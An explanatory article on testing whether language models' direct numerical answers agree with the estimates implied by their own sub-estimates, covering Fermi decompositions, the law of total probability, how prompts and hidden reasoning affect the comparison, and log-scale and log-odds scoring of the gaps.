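# Do Language Models' Numerical Answers Agree with Their Own Sub-Estimates?

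## What is compared: a direct answer and an answer built from parts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question that calls for a number, such as the size of a market, the chance that a factory closes, or the share of voters who hold some opinion. A user can ask for the number directly, or ask for the quantities needed to calculate it and do the arithmetic. Nothing in the way these models produce text guarantees that the two results agree. Most studies that measure the disagreement are recent preprints, and very few of them concern everyday estimation questions.

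In an invented example, someone asks a model how many haircuts hairdressers give in a year in a country of 50 million people, and the model answers 150 million. In a separate conversation, the same person asks how many haircuts one inhabitant has in a year, and the model answers six. Six haircuts for each of 50 million people make 300 million, twice the first answer.

The 150 million is the *direct estimate*, the number a model gives when asked for the target quantity. The *decomposition* is the formula that expresses the target through other quantities, here population times haircuts per person. The answer of six is a *sub-estimate*, the model's own figure for one of the quantities in the formula. The population is not a sub-estimate, because the question supplies it. Putting six into the formula yields the *implied estimate*, 300 million. The model never states this number; whoever runs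 the comparison calculates it, so that the model's multiplication errors don't affect the result. The *gap* is the direct estimate minus the implied estimate, taken on a logarithmic scale for quantities so that it measures the ratio of the two numbers. In the example, the gap is negative because the direct estimate is lower.

### Estimation by parts

This way of working is usually called Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making good rough estimates from very little data. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, turned it into a test for AI systems. They collected 928 questions from quizzes, web pages and olympiads, and wrote each solution as a small program that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the answers to sub-questions. To estimate how many litres of water a school uses in a week, for example,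 the program multiplies 18 litres per student per day by 516 students to get the daily consumption, then multiplies that by 7 days to get 65,016 litres.

Part of a decomposition can itself be broken into parts, as with the school's daily consumption. Most questions can also be decomposed in more than one way. To find how many dump trucks it would take to carry off Mount Everest, a solver can divide the mountain's volume by a truck's, or multiply the number of trucks needed for Mount Rainier by the number of Rainiers that fit into Everest. Each formula gives the model another implied estimate, and these estimates can disagree with one another as well as with the direct answer.

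Kalyan and colleagues also noticed that when they trained a model to predict both the answer and the program, running the program typically gave a different number from the predicted answer. They did not think it obvious which number to prefer. The problem therefore predates current systems, but the result is limited evidence about them, because the models in the study were far weaker and missed the reference answer by two orders of magnitude on average.

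According to *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025), an exploratory study of Fermi questions, contestants in science olympiads get full points for any answer of the same order of magnitude as the reference. If the true number of haircuts were 200 million, a marker would accept both 150 million and 300 million, so this test of accuracy would miss the twofold gap between them.

### Products, sums and weighted averages

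Decompositions come in three basic forms. One is the product, which includes the haircut formula and most Fermi solutions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to break the quantity into a short chain of factors, such as population times rate times fraction. If one factor is twice as large as it should be, the result is too, unless another factor is too small.

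An answer can be built by adding parts when a total consists of groups that do not overlap. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) examines models as stand-ins for survey respondents and gives a simple example where the sum fails. Asked separately, a model reports 100 Black men, 102 non-Black men and 300 men in total, but the two groups add up to 202. This cannot happen in a real survey, because the total and the groups count the same people. A model answers each question afresh, without a shared list of respondents to keep its answers consistent.

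The third form, the weighted average, applies to rates, shares and probabilities. If men have eight haircuts a year and women four, and each sex makes up half the population, the average person has six. The weights can come from outside the model. *Das Man* takes the weights for its demographic groups from an American election survey, much as the population is given in the haircut question.

For probabilities the weighted average has a name, the *law of total probability*. It applies when a set of cases covers every possibility and no two cases can hold at once. With two cases, A and not-A, the probability of an event X is

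P(X) = P(A) × P(X if A) + P(not-A) × P(X if not-A),

and with more cases the sum simply has more terms. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests models on made-up situations in which every one of these probabilities has an exact value. In one of them, news sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close by the end of the year. Some sources are careful and right 85% of the time, others careless and right 55% of the time, and the model has to judge from past reports which kind it is dealing with. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. Given everything in the prompt, the Gazette is careful with probability 25.8%. The plant closes with probability 11.4% if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. So the probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, which is 0.307, or about 31%.

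A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components. If a model gives the Gazette an 11.4% chance of closure in one of the two cases and 37.4% in the other, an overall estimate of 45% is inconsistent with those answers, however likely each case is.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) combines sums and products in its study of two systems that sort a text into categories and return a probability for each. The probability of a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities of the narrow categories inside it. The probability of a narrow category should equal the probability of the broad category times the probability of the narrow one given the broad one. A system can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose the broad category "banking" contains only "lost card" and "card limit". Asked directly, a system gives these 30% and 20%, and gives banking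 50%, so the sum is right. Told to assume that the message is about banking, it gives each narrow category 50%. The products are then 25% each, which match neither of its direct answers.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

*Coherence* is agreement among a model's answers, whether or not they are true. *Accuracy* is how close an answer is to the true value. The textile plant example shows how the two can differ, since its true values are known. Both sets of model answers in this table are invented.

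| Quantity | Exact value | Coherent but false | Incoherent, direct answer true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gazette is careful | 25.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Plant closes if the Gazette is careful | 11.4% | 60% | 11.4% |
| Plant closes if the Gazette is careless | 37.4% | 80% | 37.4% |
| Implied estimate of closure | 30.7% | 70% | 24.4% |
| Direct estimate of closure | 30.7% | 70% | 30.7% |

The answers in the third column are perfectly consistent with each other, but all of them are wrong. In the last column, the direct estimate is exactly right, but a misjudgment of the Gazette lowers the implied estimate by six percentage points. Comparing the direct and implied estimates would flag only the model in the last column.

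Coherence is still worth measuring because doing so doesn't require knowing the true value. When the formula is exact, the direct and implied estimates are for the same quantity, so if they differ, at least one is wrong, though the gap doesn't show which. If they match, both could still be wrong by the same amount, however large.

*Calibration* is a third property, and it applies to a set of answers, so a single haircut estimate cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model can be calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones. If 70% of the statements in a test are true, a model that answers "70%" to every one is perfectly calibrated on that test. Matta, Naphade and Zou make this criticism in *Rethinking Uncertainty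 Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), and add that calibration depends on the choice of test questions and does not measure internal consistency. The model that always answers 70% illustrates both points. If each statement is replaced by its negation, only 30% of the new statements are true, but the model still answers 70%, so it is no longer calibrated. It has also given each statement and its negation a combined probability of 140%, when the two should sum to 100%.

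*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) discusses a milder pair, 0.7 for "the claim is supported" and 0.6 for "the claim is not supported". These add up to more than 1, and an old argument from probability theory explains why that is a defect. Suppose someone treats the two numbers as fair prices and buys two tickets, one that pays a dollar if the claim is supported and one that pays a dollar if it is not. The tickets cost $1.30 together and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses 30 cents either way. There is also a more ordinary problem for software that acts on such numbers. With a threshold at 0.5, it accepts or rejects the claim depending on whether the question was phrased with a "not".

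Coherence is necessary for a useful set of probabilities but far from sufficient, because a system can achieve it trivially. Li and colleagues use questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. A system that always gives a probability of 1/3 that a label applies and 2/3 that it doesn't would pass every check they devised, but its answers would provide no information about any item.

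### "Belief", "self-consistency" and "incoherence"

Measuring a gap between answers, as in the haircut example, requires only a thin notion of *belief* as a stable disposition to answer, meaning that the model gives roughly the same figure when someone rewords or repeats the question. In this sense, a model can have a stable answer of 150 million to one question and six to another, and the two need not be consistent with each other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a related notion. It infers a single hidden number from a model's answers to some prompts, treating each answer as a noisy sign of that number, and tests whether the number predicts the model's answers to other prompts. Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs in a fuller sense. Joy cautions that telling a model to assume a category changes both the instructions and the available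 options, so separate answers may rest on different readings of the question, and claims about internal beliefs would need further evidence.

Coherence is easily confused with "self-consistency", which is best known as the name of a technique from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The model works through the same problem many times, with some randomness in each attempt, and the most frequent final answer is used. With 40 attempts per problem, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Self-consistency compares repeated answers to one question, whereas coherence concerns answers to different questions that a formula connects. If the haircut model answered 150 million in 35 of 40 attempts, the technique would return 150 million, and the implied estimate would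 still be twice as large.

*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such techniques, uses "internal consistency" more broadly for agreement among sampled outputs and proposes the hypothesis that "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". Even if that holds for repeated attempts at one problem, it would be a mistake to extend it to coherence. The answers about the textile plant are a counterexample, since they were constructed to be coherent but false, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that coherence and correctness do not scale together.

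*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses "incoherence" in a second sense. It splits a model's error into a systematic part (bias) and a part that changes from one attempt to the next (variance), with error = bias² + variance. Its "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. This ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its answers vary but are right on average. Suppose again that the true number of haircuts is 200 million. A model that answers 150 million on every attempt has an error-incoherence of 0, even if its sub-estimate implies 300 million. A model that answers 100 million half the time and 300 million the other half has an error-incoherence of 1, because its average answer is correct. Unlike the gap, this measure requires knowing the true value.

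### Three possible sources of a gap

The model's two haircut numbers differ by a factor of two, but this gap alone does not show that its stable answers contradict one another. Part of the gap may be *decomposition error*, which arises because the formula does not equal the target quantity; some people, for instance, have their hair cut at home. Another part may be *wording noise*, the variation in a model's answers when someone rephrases a question or asks it again. Only *persistent incoherence*, the gap that remains once the formula is right and the noise has averaged out, shows that the stable answers conflict. Potash makes the same distinction between noise and persistence by asking each model questions in three wordings.

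## How the two answers are obtained

To repeat the haircut comparison on a real model, a researcher writes the target question, fixes the sub-questions, asks each one in its own conversation, takes one number from each reply, and does the arithmetic outside the model. A mistake at any step can create a false gap between the two answers or hide a real one.

### Writing the questions

The target question has to specify the unit, the period and what counts. If it doesn't say whether a beard trim is a haircut, a model may include trims in the national total but not in the per-person figure, and the two answers will differ even if each is correct under its own definition. Every question also needs the same background. Potash repeats the full set of records before each question about the textile plant, because without them a model would have to guess what information the other answers were based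 on.

The researcher should choose the sub-questions before seeing any answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* includes prompts for several routes to the same Fermi estimate, such as scaling down from a national total, scaling up from a single person, or multiplying a rate by a duration. A researcher who tried them all after seeing the direct estimate could probably find one route that agrees with it and another that doesn't.

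For probabilities, Potash asks one question about the target event and two about each case: how probable the case is, and how probable the event is if the case holds. The textile plant therefore takes five questions, and a faulty pump with three possible causes takes seven. Asking separately for "careful" and "careless", instead of subtracting the first answer from 100%, reveals answers that don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them to do so reduced the average gap by at most about a quarter in any of the seven models.

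Some questions are also too easy to be a useful test. If the plant were equally likely to close whether or not the Gazette is careful, a model could give any probability of carefulness without changing the weighted average. Potash therefore kept only items in which the conditional probabilities differ by at least 10 to 15 percentage points, and in which the probabilities of the event and of each case lie between 10% and 90%. In these questions, the model learns from "a completely reliable check" that the Gazette is careful. Simply instructing the model to assume this might produce different answers, but Potash did not test that.

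### Separate and shared conversations

Asking the two questions in separate conversations prevents the model from deriving one answer from the other, provided that no memory feature carries text between them. In a single conversation, a model that has just answered 150 million and is then asked how many haircuts one person has in a year can divide 150 million by 50 million and answer three, whatever it would have said otherwise. The gap between the two answers then disappears. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, take the same precaution when they ask models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate context, for a diagnostic decision. Experimenters can't separate the two questions as cleanly with people, because stating a belief can influence what a person does next.

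A shared conversation tests whether the model can reconcile its numbers when they appear together. This matters for a model that will work through a long analysis in one sitting, but it is a different ability. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared the two designs using short character sketches. One describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. The model estimates the probability that he drives a truck for a living, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, that both are true, and that at least one is. The probability that both are true cannot be higher than the probability that he drives a truck.

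Jhang subtracted the probability given to the less likely statement from the probability given to both statements being true. Across 20 sketches, this difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in separate conversations than in a shared one for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Seeing the statements together thus lowered the probability of both relative to that of the less likely statement, but by less than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Separate questions did not necessarily produce more violations, because Sonnet and the high-effort Gemini setting still gave both statements together a lower average probability than the less likely one alone.

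A prompt can also require the model's numbers to add up. In another of Jhang's experiments, four models that answer without a reasoning phase gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which was true. When the prompt required the probabilities to sum to 100%, the average error was 8.7 percentage points. Without that requirement, it was 7.4 when the model gave all three in one reply and Jhang rescaled them afterwards, and 7.0 when each option had its own conversation before rescaling. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, but requiring the sum made the probabilities slightly less accurate.

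### Hidden working

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. When asked for the national number of haircuts, such a model may assume six per person, multiply by the population and reply "300 million". The researcher records this as the direct estimate, asks about one person in a new conversation, gets six, and finds no gap. But the answers may agree only because the model used the same per-person figure both times, so the agreement doesn't show whether the model has any estimate of the total apart from that calculation.

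Asking for only the answer shortens the visible reply but does not stop a model from reasoning first. Potash ended every question with an instruction to reply with only a probability, yet the seven models averaged between 400 and 16,900 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

A lower effort setting shortens a model's reasoning, but effort labels are not comparable between companies. In Potash's test, Grok 4.7 on "low" used about 7,200 reasoning tokens per answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol on "medium" used 400. Even 400 tokens is enough to multiply a population by a rate, so a model on low effort can still break the question into sub-estimates in its hidden reasoning.

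Where the provider allows it, switching reasoning off comes closest to getting an unaided estimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* switches it off and also requires the number on the first line, with the explanation after it. When the prompt asks for a chain of factors, the model therefore has to give a number before it writes down any factor, so the explanation can't influence the estimate and may simply justify it. The network could still do some calculation internally before it produces the first digit.

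With reasoning off, however, the researcher measures a weaker system than the one most people use. Jhang tested four models without a reasoning phase on problems that required updating a probability given new evidence. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they answered immediately and 0.8 when the prompt asked for a short calculation first. A gap found with reasoning off may never appear for a user who leaves it on. It makes sense to run the comparison with reasoning on and with it off, each time using the same setting for the target and the sub-questions, since otherwise the gap partly reflects the difference between the two modes. Where the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, the researcher should record it, because a short reply can follow a long calculation.

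### Numbers, ranges and token probabilities

Most studies use single-number answers, which are easy to combine but ambiguous when the quantity is uncertain. If a market is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 12 million dollars, the median is 2 million and the mean is 5 million. Unless the question specifies the median or the mean, a model can give a median for the total and a mean for one of the parts.

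Quantiles provide more information than single numbers. A researcher might request a low value that the true figure has a 10% chance of being below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. A twofold gap between the two answers matters less if the model's range runs from 50 million to 600 million haircuts. However, quantiles can't simply be multiplied. If two independent factors each have a 10% chance of exceeding their high values, both exceed them only 1% of the time, so the product of the high values is too extreme to serve as the high value for the total. The researcher has to draw many values from each range and multiply those, which requires assumptions about the shape of the ranges and whether the factors are independent. The ranges themselves may also be poor. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites earlier work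 that found models overconfident in the intervals they give for Fermi questions.

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can use them instead of the number the model states. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so for a yes-or-no question, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" can replace a stated percentage. Quantities are harder, because a model can write 150 million in several ways. A high probability for the text "30%" means only that the model is likely to write "30%", not that the event is likely.

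These two ways of getting a probability can disagree. Hu and Levy (2023) showed this for questions about language in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", they could read off the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the words in a prompt and ask the model what comes next. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. The tasks were to predict the last word of 606 texts, pick the more plausible ending in 395 pairs, and judge the grammar of 735 pairs of sentences, both one sentence at a time and side by side.

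Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and agreement between the two methods weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word. In a preliminary Mandarin test of GPT-3.5, however, prompting did better on side-by-side grammar comparisons, with an accuracy of 0.8 against 0.6 for the direct reading. The models are old and none of the questions asked for an estimate of a quantity, so the size of the disagreement doesn't carry over to current systems. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a more recent review by Steyvers and Peters, which found a similar, persistent gap for confidence, where stated figures are less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. A comparison that took the direct estimate from token probabilities and the sub-estimates from stated numbers would therefore mix two measures.

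Researchers often have no choice of method. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. OpenAI also restricted access for another model two days before a conference accepted their paper.

### Several estimates in one reply

Another option is to ask for several estimates at once and average them. Jhang's main experiment compares this format with a single direct answer, using GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort, and the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. When asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that Tomasz is both a truck driver and a club member. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, whose weighted average is 1.925%. The model writes each estimate with access to its earlier ones, so the five can't replace five separate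 attempts.

The experiment covers five kinds of judgment in which people show well-known biases. Of 45 tests planned in advance, some of which were not about the format, 11 found an effect that survived the study's checks. Only one effect was clearly larger than the threshold of interest, and it was harmful. A model that learns that something has happened should give its probability as 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's shortfall from 100% by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

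The format had no confirmed effect on the judgments about Tomasz and others like him, or on a preference for the status quo, although the study can't rule out small effects. Jhang showed models a random number before they estimated factual quantities. Qwen3-8B's direct estimates had an index of 0.95, where 1 means they moved fully in proportion to the random number. In descriptive comparisons, the five-estimate format cut this index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

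A follow-up with the four models that have no reasoning phase separated the effect of requesting several estimates from the effect of averaging them. On the updating problems, the average error was 5.1 points for a single answer, 7.8 when the models were asked for several estimates, and 10.5 when they were also asked for weights. Using or ignoring the weights in the same replies changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the request itself had altered the estimates. On problems that presented the same facts as either success or failure rates, the weighted format had a lower error than a single answer, but only because of one model, Gemma 4 26B. Without it, the weighted format would have raised the error by 2.8 points on average. Asking for five estimates is therefore not a neutral way to improve a direct answer, and a researcher who does this for the target should also do it for the parts.

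### Extracting and combining the numbers

A program usually reads the replies, and a number it misreads can't be told apart from incoherence. Most of the models in Potash's test replied with only a number or ended with it, but GLM 5.3, and sometimes Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the answer first and then mentioned other probabilities in an explanation. A program that always took the last number would record one of those instead. Potash's final version looks for a last line that contains only a probability, then a first line that does, then a number after a phrase such as "final answer", and otherwise takes the last number. Compared with the values recorded during the run, these rules changed 4 of GLM's answers and 125 of Haiku's answers to 1,890 prompts. Potash checked every change by hand.

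Units cause larger errors. If a model replies "150" and means millions, the program records a number a million times too small. A bare "0.5" could mean a half or half a percent. Jhang guards against this by requiring a last line with a percent sign. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* warns in its prompts that a dropped or extra factor of ten is the most common failure in Fermi estimates. Such an error would be much larger than the twofold gap in the haircut example. The full reply is worth keeping because the number alone doesn't show whether the model miscounted zeros or made a bad estimate.

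Some replies contain a range instead of a single number, so the researcher needs to decide in advance how to convert a range into one number. For "10 million to 1 billion", the ordinary midpoint is 505 million, while the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product, is 100 million. The geometric midpoint is more suitable when the gap between the two answers is measured as a ratio.

Refusals and unfinished replies leave gaps in the data. If a model refuses the hardest sub-questions most often, dropping them makes the model look more coherent than it is. When a reply was cut off, Potash asked again with a higher length limit, until no reply was incomplete. Jhang allowed one retry, which left 21 of 22,212 answers missing, but even one missing answer can change a result. With low-effort Gemini, the five-estimate format appeared to shift judgments made after learning an outcome by 1.6 percentage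 points. Filling in the one missing item with the least favourable possible value reduced the shift to 1.1 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. This method works for probabilities because they must lie between 0% and 100%. Quantities such as a number of haircuts have no upper limit, so there is no worst value to fill in. For these, Jhang used only questions with a complete set of answers.

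The researcher does the arithmetic last, using the unrounded sub-estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* applies the same principle within a single reply. One of its prompts has the model list its factors on one line and state their product on the next. A calculator also multiplies the factors, and if the two products differ, the model has made an arithmetic error.

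## How the gap is scored

For quantities, the gap is the difference between two logarithms:

gap = log10(direct estimate) − log10(implied estimate)

In the haircut example, the gap is log10(150 million) − log10(300 million), which equals log10(150/300), or about −0.30. The answers differ by a factor of two, since 10 to the power of 0.30 is about 2. A gap of 1 or −1 means the answers differ by a factor of ten, and a gap of 0 means they match.

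### Ratios for quantities

Plain differences are hard to compare across questions. The two haircut answers are 150 million apart. If a model's answers about a school's weekly water use were 30,000 and 60,000 litres, they would be only 30,000 apart, although the second is again twice the first. In an average of plain differences, the haircut question would count 5,000 times as much as the school question. On the logarithmic scale, both gaps are −0.30. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses logarithms for the same reason to score forecasts of quantities that range from below 1 to above 100,000.

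The size of a percentage difference depends on which answer is the baseline. For example, 150 is 50% below 300, but 300 is 100% above 150. The logarithmic formula avoids this problem because swapping the answers changes only the sign.

Logarithms also suit formulas that multiply their parts. If a model doubles its estimate of one factor, the gap falls by 0.30, whatever the other factors are. In a sum, the effect depends on the size of the part. Doubling a part that makes up a tenth of the total raises the total by 10% and changes the gap by only 0.04.

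The formula works only with positive numbers. A company's profit or a town's population change can be zero or negative, so a researcher has to use plain differences for these, perhaps divided by a fixed reference value such as the company's revenue.

### Log-odds for probabilities

Ratios work less well for probabilities, because these have an upper limit. The ratio of 99% to 98% is almost 1, yet the chance that the event fails to happen is twice as large at 98% as at 99%. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. With d for the direct and i for the implied estimate, the gap is

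gap = ln(d / (1 − d)) − ln(i / (1 − i)).

Potash uses this formula. In the textile plant example, one of the invented models gave a direct estimate of 30.7% and an implied estimate of 24.4%, so its gap is +0.32.

A gap of 0.1 between probabilities corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near 50% (52.5% against 50%) and about 0.2 points near 2% (2.2% against 2%). These gaps are not comparable with gaps for quantities, because 0.30 means a factor of 2 in a quantity but a factor of 1.35 in the odds.

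The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so a single answer of "0%" could make a model's average gap infinite. Potash therefore treats any probability below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99% (clipping). Depending on the model, 6.6% to 9.6% of answers were at or beyond these limits.

Clipping makes the size of some gaps depend on an arbitrary limit. If the direct estimate is 0% and the implied estimate is 3%, the gap is −1.12 with a lower limit of 1% and −3.43 with a lower limit of 0.1%. If the two estimates are 0.1% and 1%, a lower limit of 1% raises the first to 1%, so a tenfold difference is scored as no gap. Potash's conclusions held at other limits, but that test excluded target events with true probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The choice of limit would matter more in a test on rare events.

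### Summaries over many questions

The mean signed gap keeps the plus and minus signs, so it shows whether a model's direct estimates tend to be higher or lower than its implied ones. The mean absolute gap ignores the signs and measures only the average size of the gaps. A researcher can also calculate the share of gaps that exceed a tolerance. The table applies all three measures to three invented models that each answered four questions, with a tolerance of 0.2.

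| Gaps on the four questions | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Share beyond 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 100% |
| +0.3, −0.3, +0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% |
| 0, 0, 0, −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 25% |

The mean absolute gap is the same in every row, but the models behave differently. In the top row, every direct estimate is half the implied one, so doubling the direct estimates would remove the inconsistency. In the middle row, each pair of answers also differs by a factor of two, but the gaps go in opposite directions and cancel, so the mean signed gap is zero. In the bottom row, the model's two answers match exactly on three questions and differ by a factor of 16 on the fourth.

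Potash's test found similar patterns in real results. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a mean absolute gap of 0.37 log-odds, but its mean signed gap, which Potash calculated on a smaller set of questions asked in three wordings, was only +0.14. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two figures were 0.26 and −0.11. Most of the disagreement had no common direction, so adding or subtracting a constant would not have removed it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was closer to the bottom row, with a mean absolute gap of 0.15 but a median of 0.013.

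The share of gaps larger than a set tolerance is easy to read, but it depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses. At a tolerance of 0.5 log-odds, 2 of 130 comparisons failed for GPT-6.1 Sol and 32 for Haiku. The share also counts a gap of 0.51 the same as a gap of 3, so it is best read alongside the mean absolute gap.

### Splitting one gap into its sources

The sources of a gap add up on the logarithmic scale:

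observed gap = persistent incoherence + decomposition error + noise

Each term can be positive or negative. Suppose that people have one haircut in five at home. Multiplying population by haircuts per person then overstates the number that hairdressers give, and the correct figure from the model's own sub-estimate is 240 million, not 300 million. This decomposition error accounts for −0.10 of the gap of −0.30. Suppose also that the model usually answers 190 million when asked for the total, and that 150 million was an unusually low reply. This noise accounts for another −0.10. The remaining −0.10 is persistent incoherence, the difference between the usual answer of 190 million and the 240 million that follows from the sub-estimate.

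Other splits fit the same two answers. If the model's usual answer is 240 million, noise accounts for −0.20 and there is no persistent incoherence. If nobody has a haircut at home and the model never varies its replies, the whole −0.30 is persistent incoherence. A single gap gives one equation with three unknowns, so it can't distinguish these cases. The researcher needs to repeat and reword the questions to estimate the noise, and to use outside knowledge of haircuts to estimate the decomposition error. A gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because a decomposition error of −0.10 can cancel a persistent incoherence of +0.10.

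Adding more questions tends to average noise out of the mean signed gap, but not out of the mean absolute gap. If a coherent model's gaps are +0.1 or −0.1 purely by chance, its mean absolute gap is 0.1 however many questions it answers. A decomposition error that recurs across questions stays in both averages.

### The model's own uncertainty as a tolerance

A fixed tolerance treats all questions alike, although a model may estimate a country's population much more accurately than its number of haircuts. A researcher could instead use the model's stated uncertainty, and count the implied estimate of 300 million haircuts as consistent if it falls inside the model's range for the total. If that range is 120 million to 190 million, 300 million is far outside it and looks like a contradiction.

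Even an honest range reflects how uncertain the model is, not whether its direct and implied estimates agree. A coherent model that knew very little about haircuts would give a wide range, but its two estimates would still match. If the estimates differ, they are inconsistent even when the range contains the implied one.

The bigger problem is that the ranges are usually too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) measured this with FermiEval, a collection of Fermi questions from science olympiads. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model for ranges at several confidence levels, then checked how often the ranges at each level contained the reference answer. The 99% ranges contained it about 65% of the time.

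Asking GPT-4o mini for more confidence did not make its ranges much more reliable. They contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Ranges built from the model's token probabilities did better, containing the answer 90% of the time for a target of 99%. All ranges in this test ran between whole powers of ten, so they were too coarse to show whether a twofold gap is acceptable.

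The models in FermiEval are small and outdated, but newer models have the same problem. Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 models a news search tool and asked them 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. None reached the 90% target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, as a national haircut total would be, most fell below 65%.

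*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports even lower figures for estimates that included personality and health statistics. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning effort did not significantly improve this. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal analysis, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true effect 46% of the time. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the stated ranges are too narrow in all of them.

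If the tolerance is based on a model's own ranges and those ranges are too narrow, ordinary gaps look like contradictions. Two models could both answer 150 million directly and give sub-estimates that imply 300 million, and only the one with the narrower range would fail the test. The researcher would then have mistaken overconfidence for incoherence. A model could also pass every test by giving enormous ranges.

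Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction to widen the ranges. They measured how far the true values fell outside the stated ranges on 500 other questions with known answers, then widened every range by enough to cover the desired share. This brought coverage close to the target. But the correction requires true answers to similar questions, and one of the main advantages of testing coherence is that it doesn't need true answers. A tolerance chosen in advance, or one based on how much the model's replies vary, keeps that advantage.

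### Inconsistency as a trader's profit

Research on forecasting offers another way to score probabilities. It builds on the argument about tickets, in which someone who treats inconsistent probabilities as fair prices loses money whatever happens. But if prices are fixed, a trader can buy any number of ticket pairs, so even a tiny inconsistency would yield unlimited profit, and the profit can't be used to measure the size of the inconsistency.

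*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) solves this with a market whose prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves an event's price from an old value to a new one receives ln(new/old) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)) dollars if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, whatever the outcome.

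In one of their examples, a model gives the same event 70% in one wording and 40% in another. The numbers could equally be a direct and an implied estimate. The trader moves both prices to 55.5%. If the event happens, the trader loses 23 cents on the first bet and wins 33 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader wins 39 cents on the first and loses 30 on the second. The profit is 9.5 cents either way, before rounding. The general formula is

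profit = −2 ln(√(d × i) + √((1 − d) × (1 − i))).

It also covers estimates implied by a product or a weighted average, because with these logarithmic payments the bets on the parts add up to a bet on the whole. The table compares the profit with the log-odds gap, without clipping.

| Direct and implied estimate | Difference | Log-odds gap | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 0.41 | 1.0 cent |
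| 11% and 1% | 10 points | 2.50 | 5.7 cents |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.9 points | 2.31 | 0.5 cents |
| 30.7% and 24.4% (textile plant) | 6.3 points | 0.32 | 0.5 cents |

Both scores penalise a 10-point difference more heavily near 0% than near 50%, but they differ on very rare events. The log-odds gap between 1% and 0.1% is seven times as large as the textile plant's, yet the trader earns the same half cent. That profit is small because the event will almost certainly not happen at either price, and the trader has to make a profit in that case too. Log-odds are therefore the better choice when a tenfold error in a small risk matters.

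Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if the profit is at least 1 cent, which is the profit when a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The textile plant answers would pass this test.

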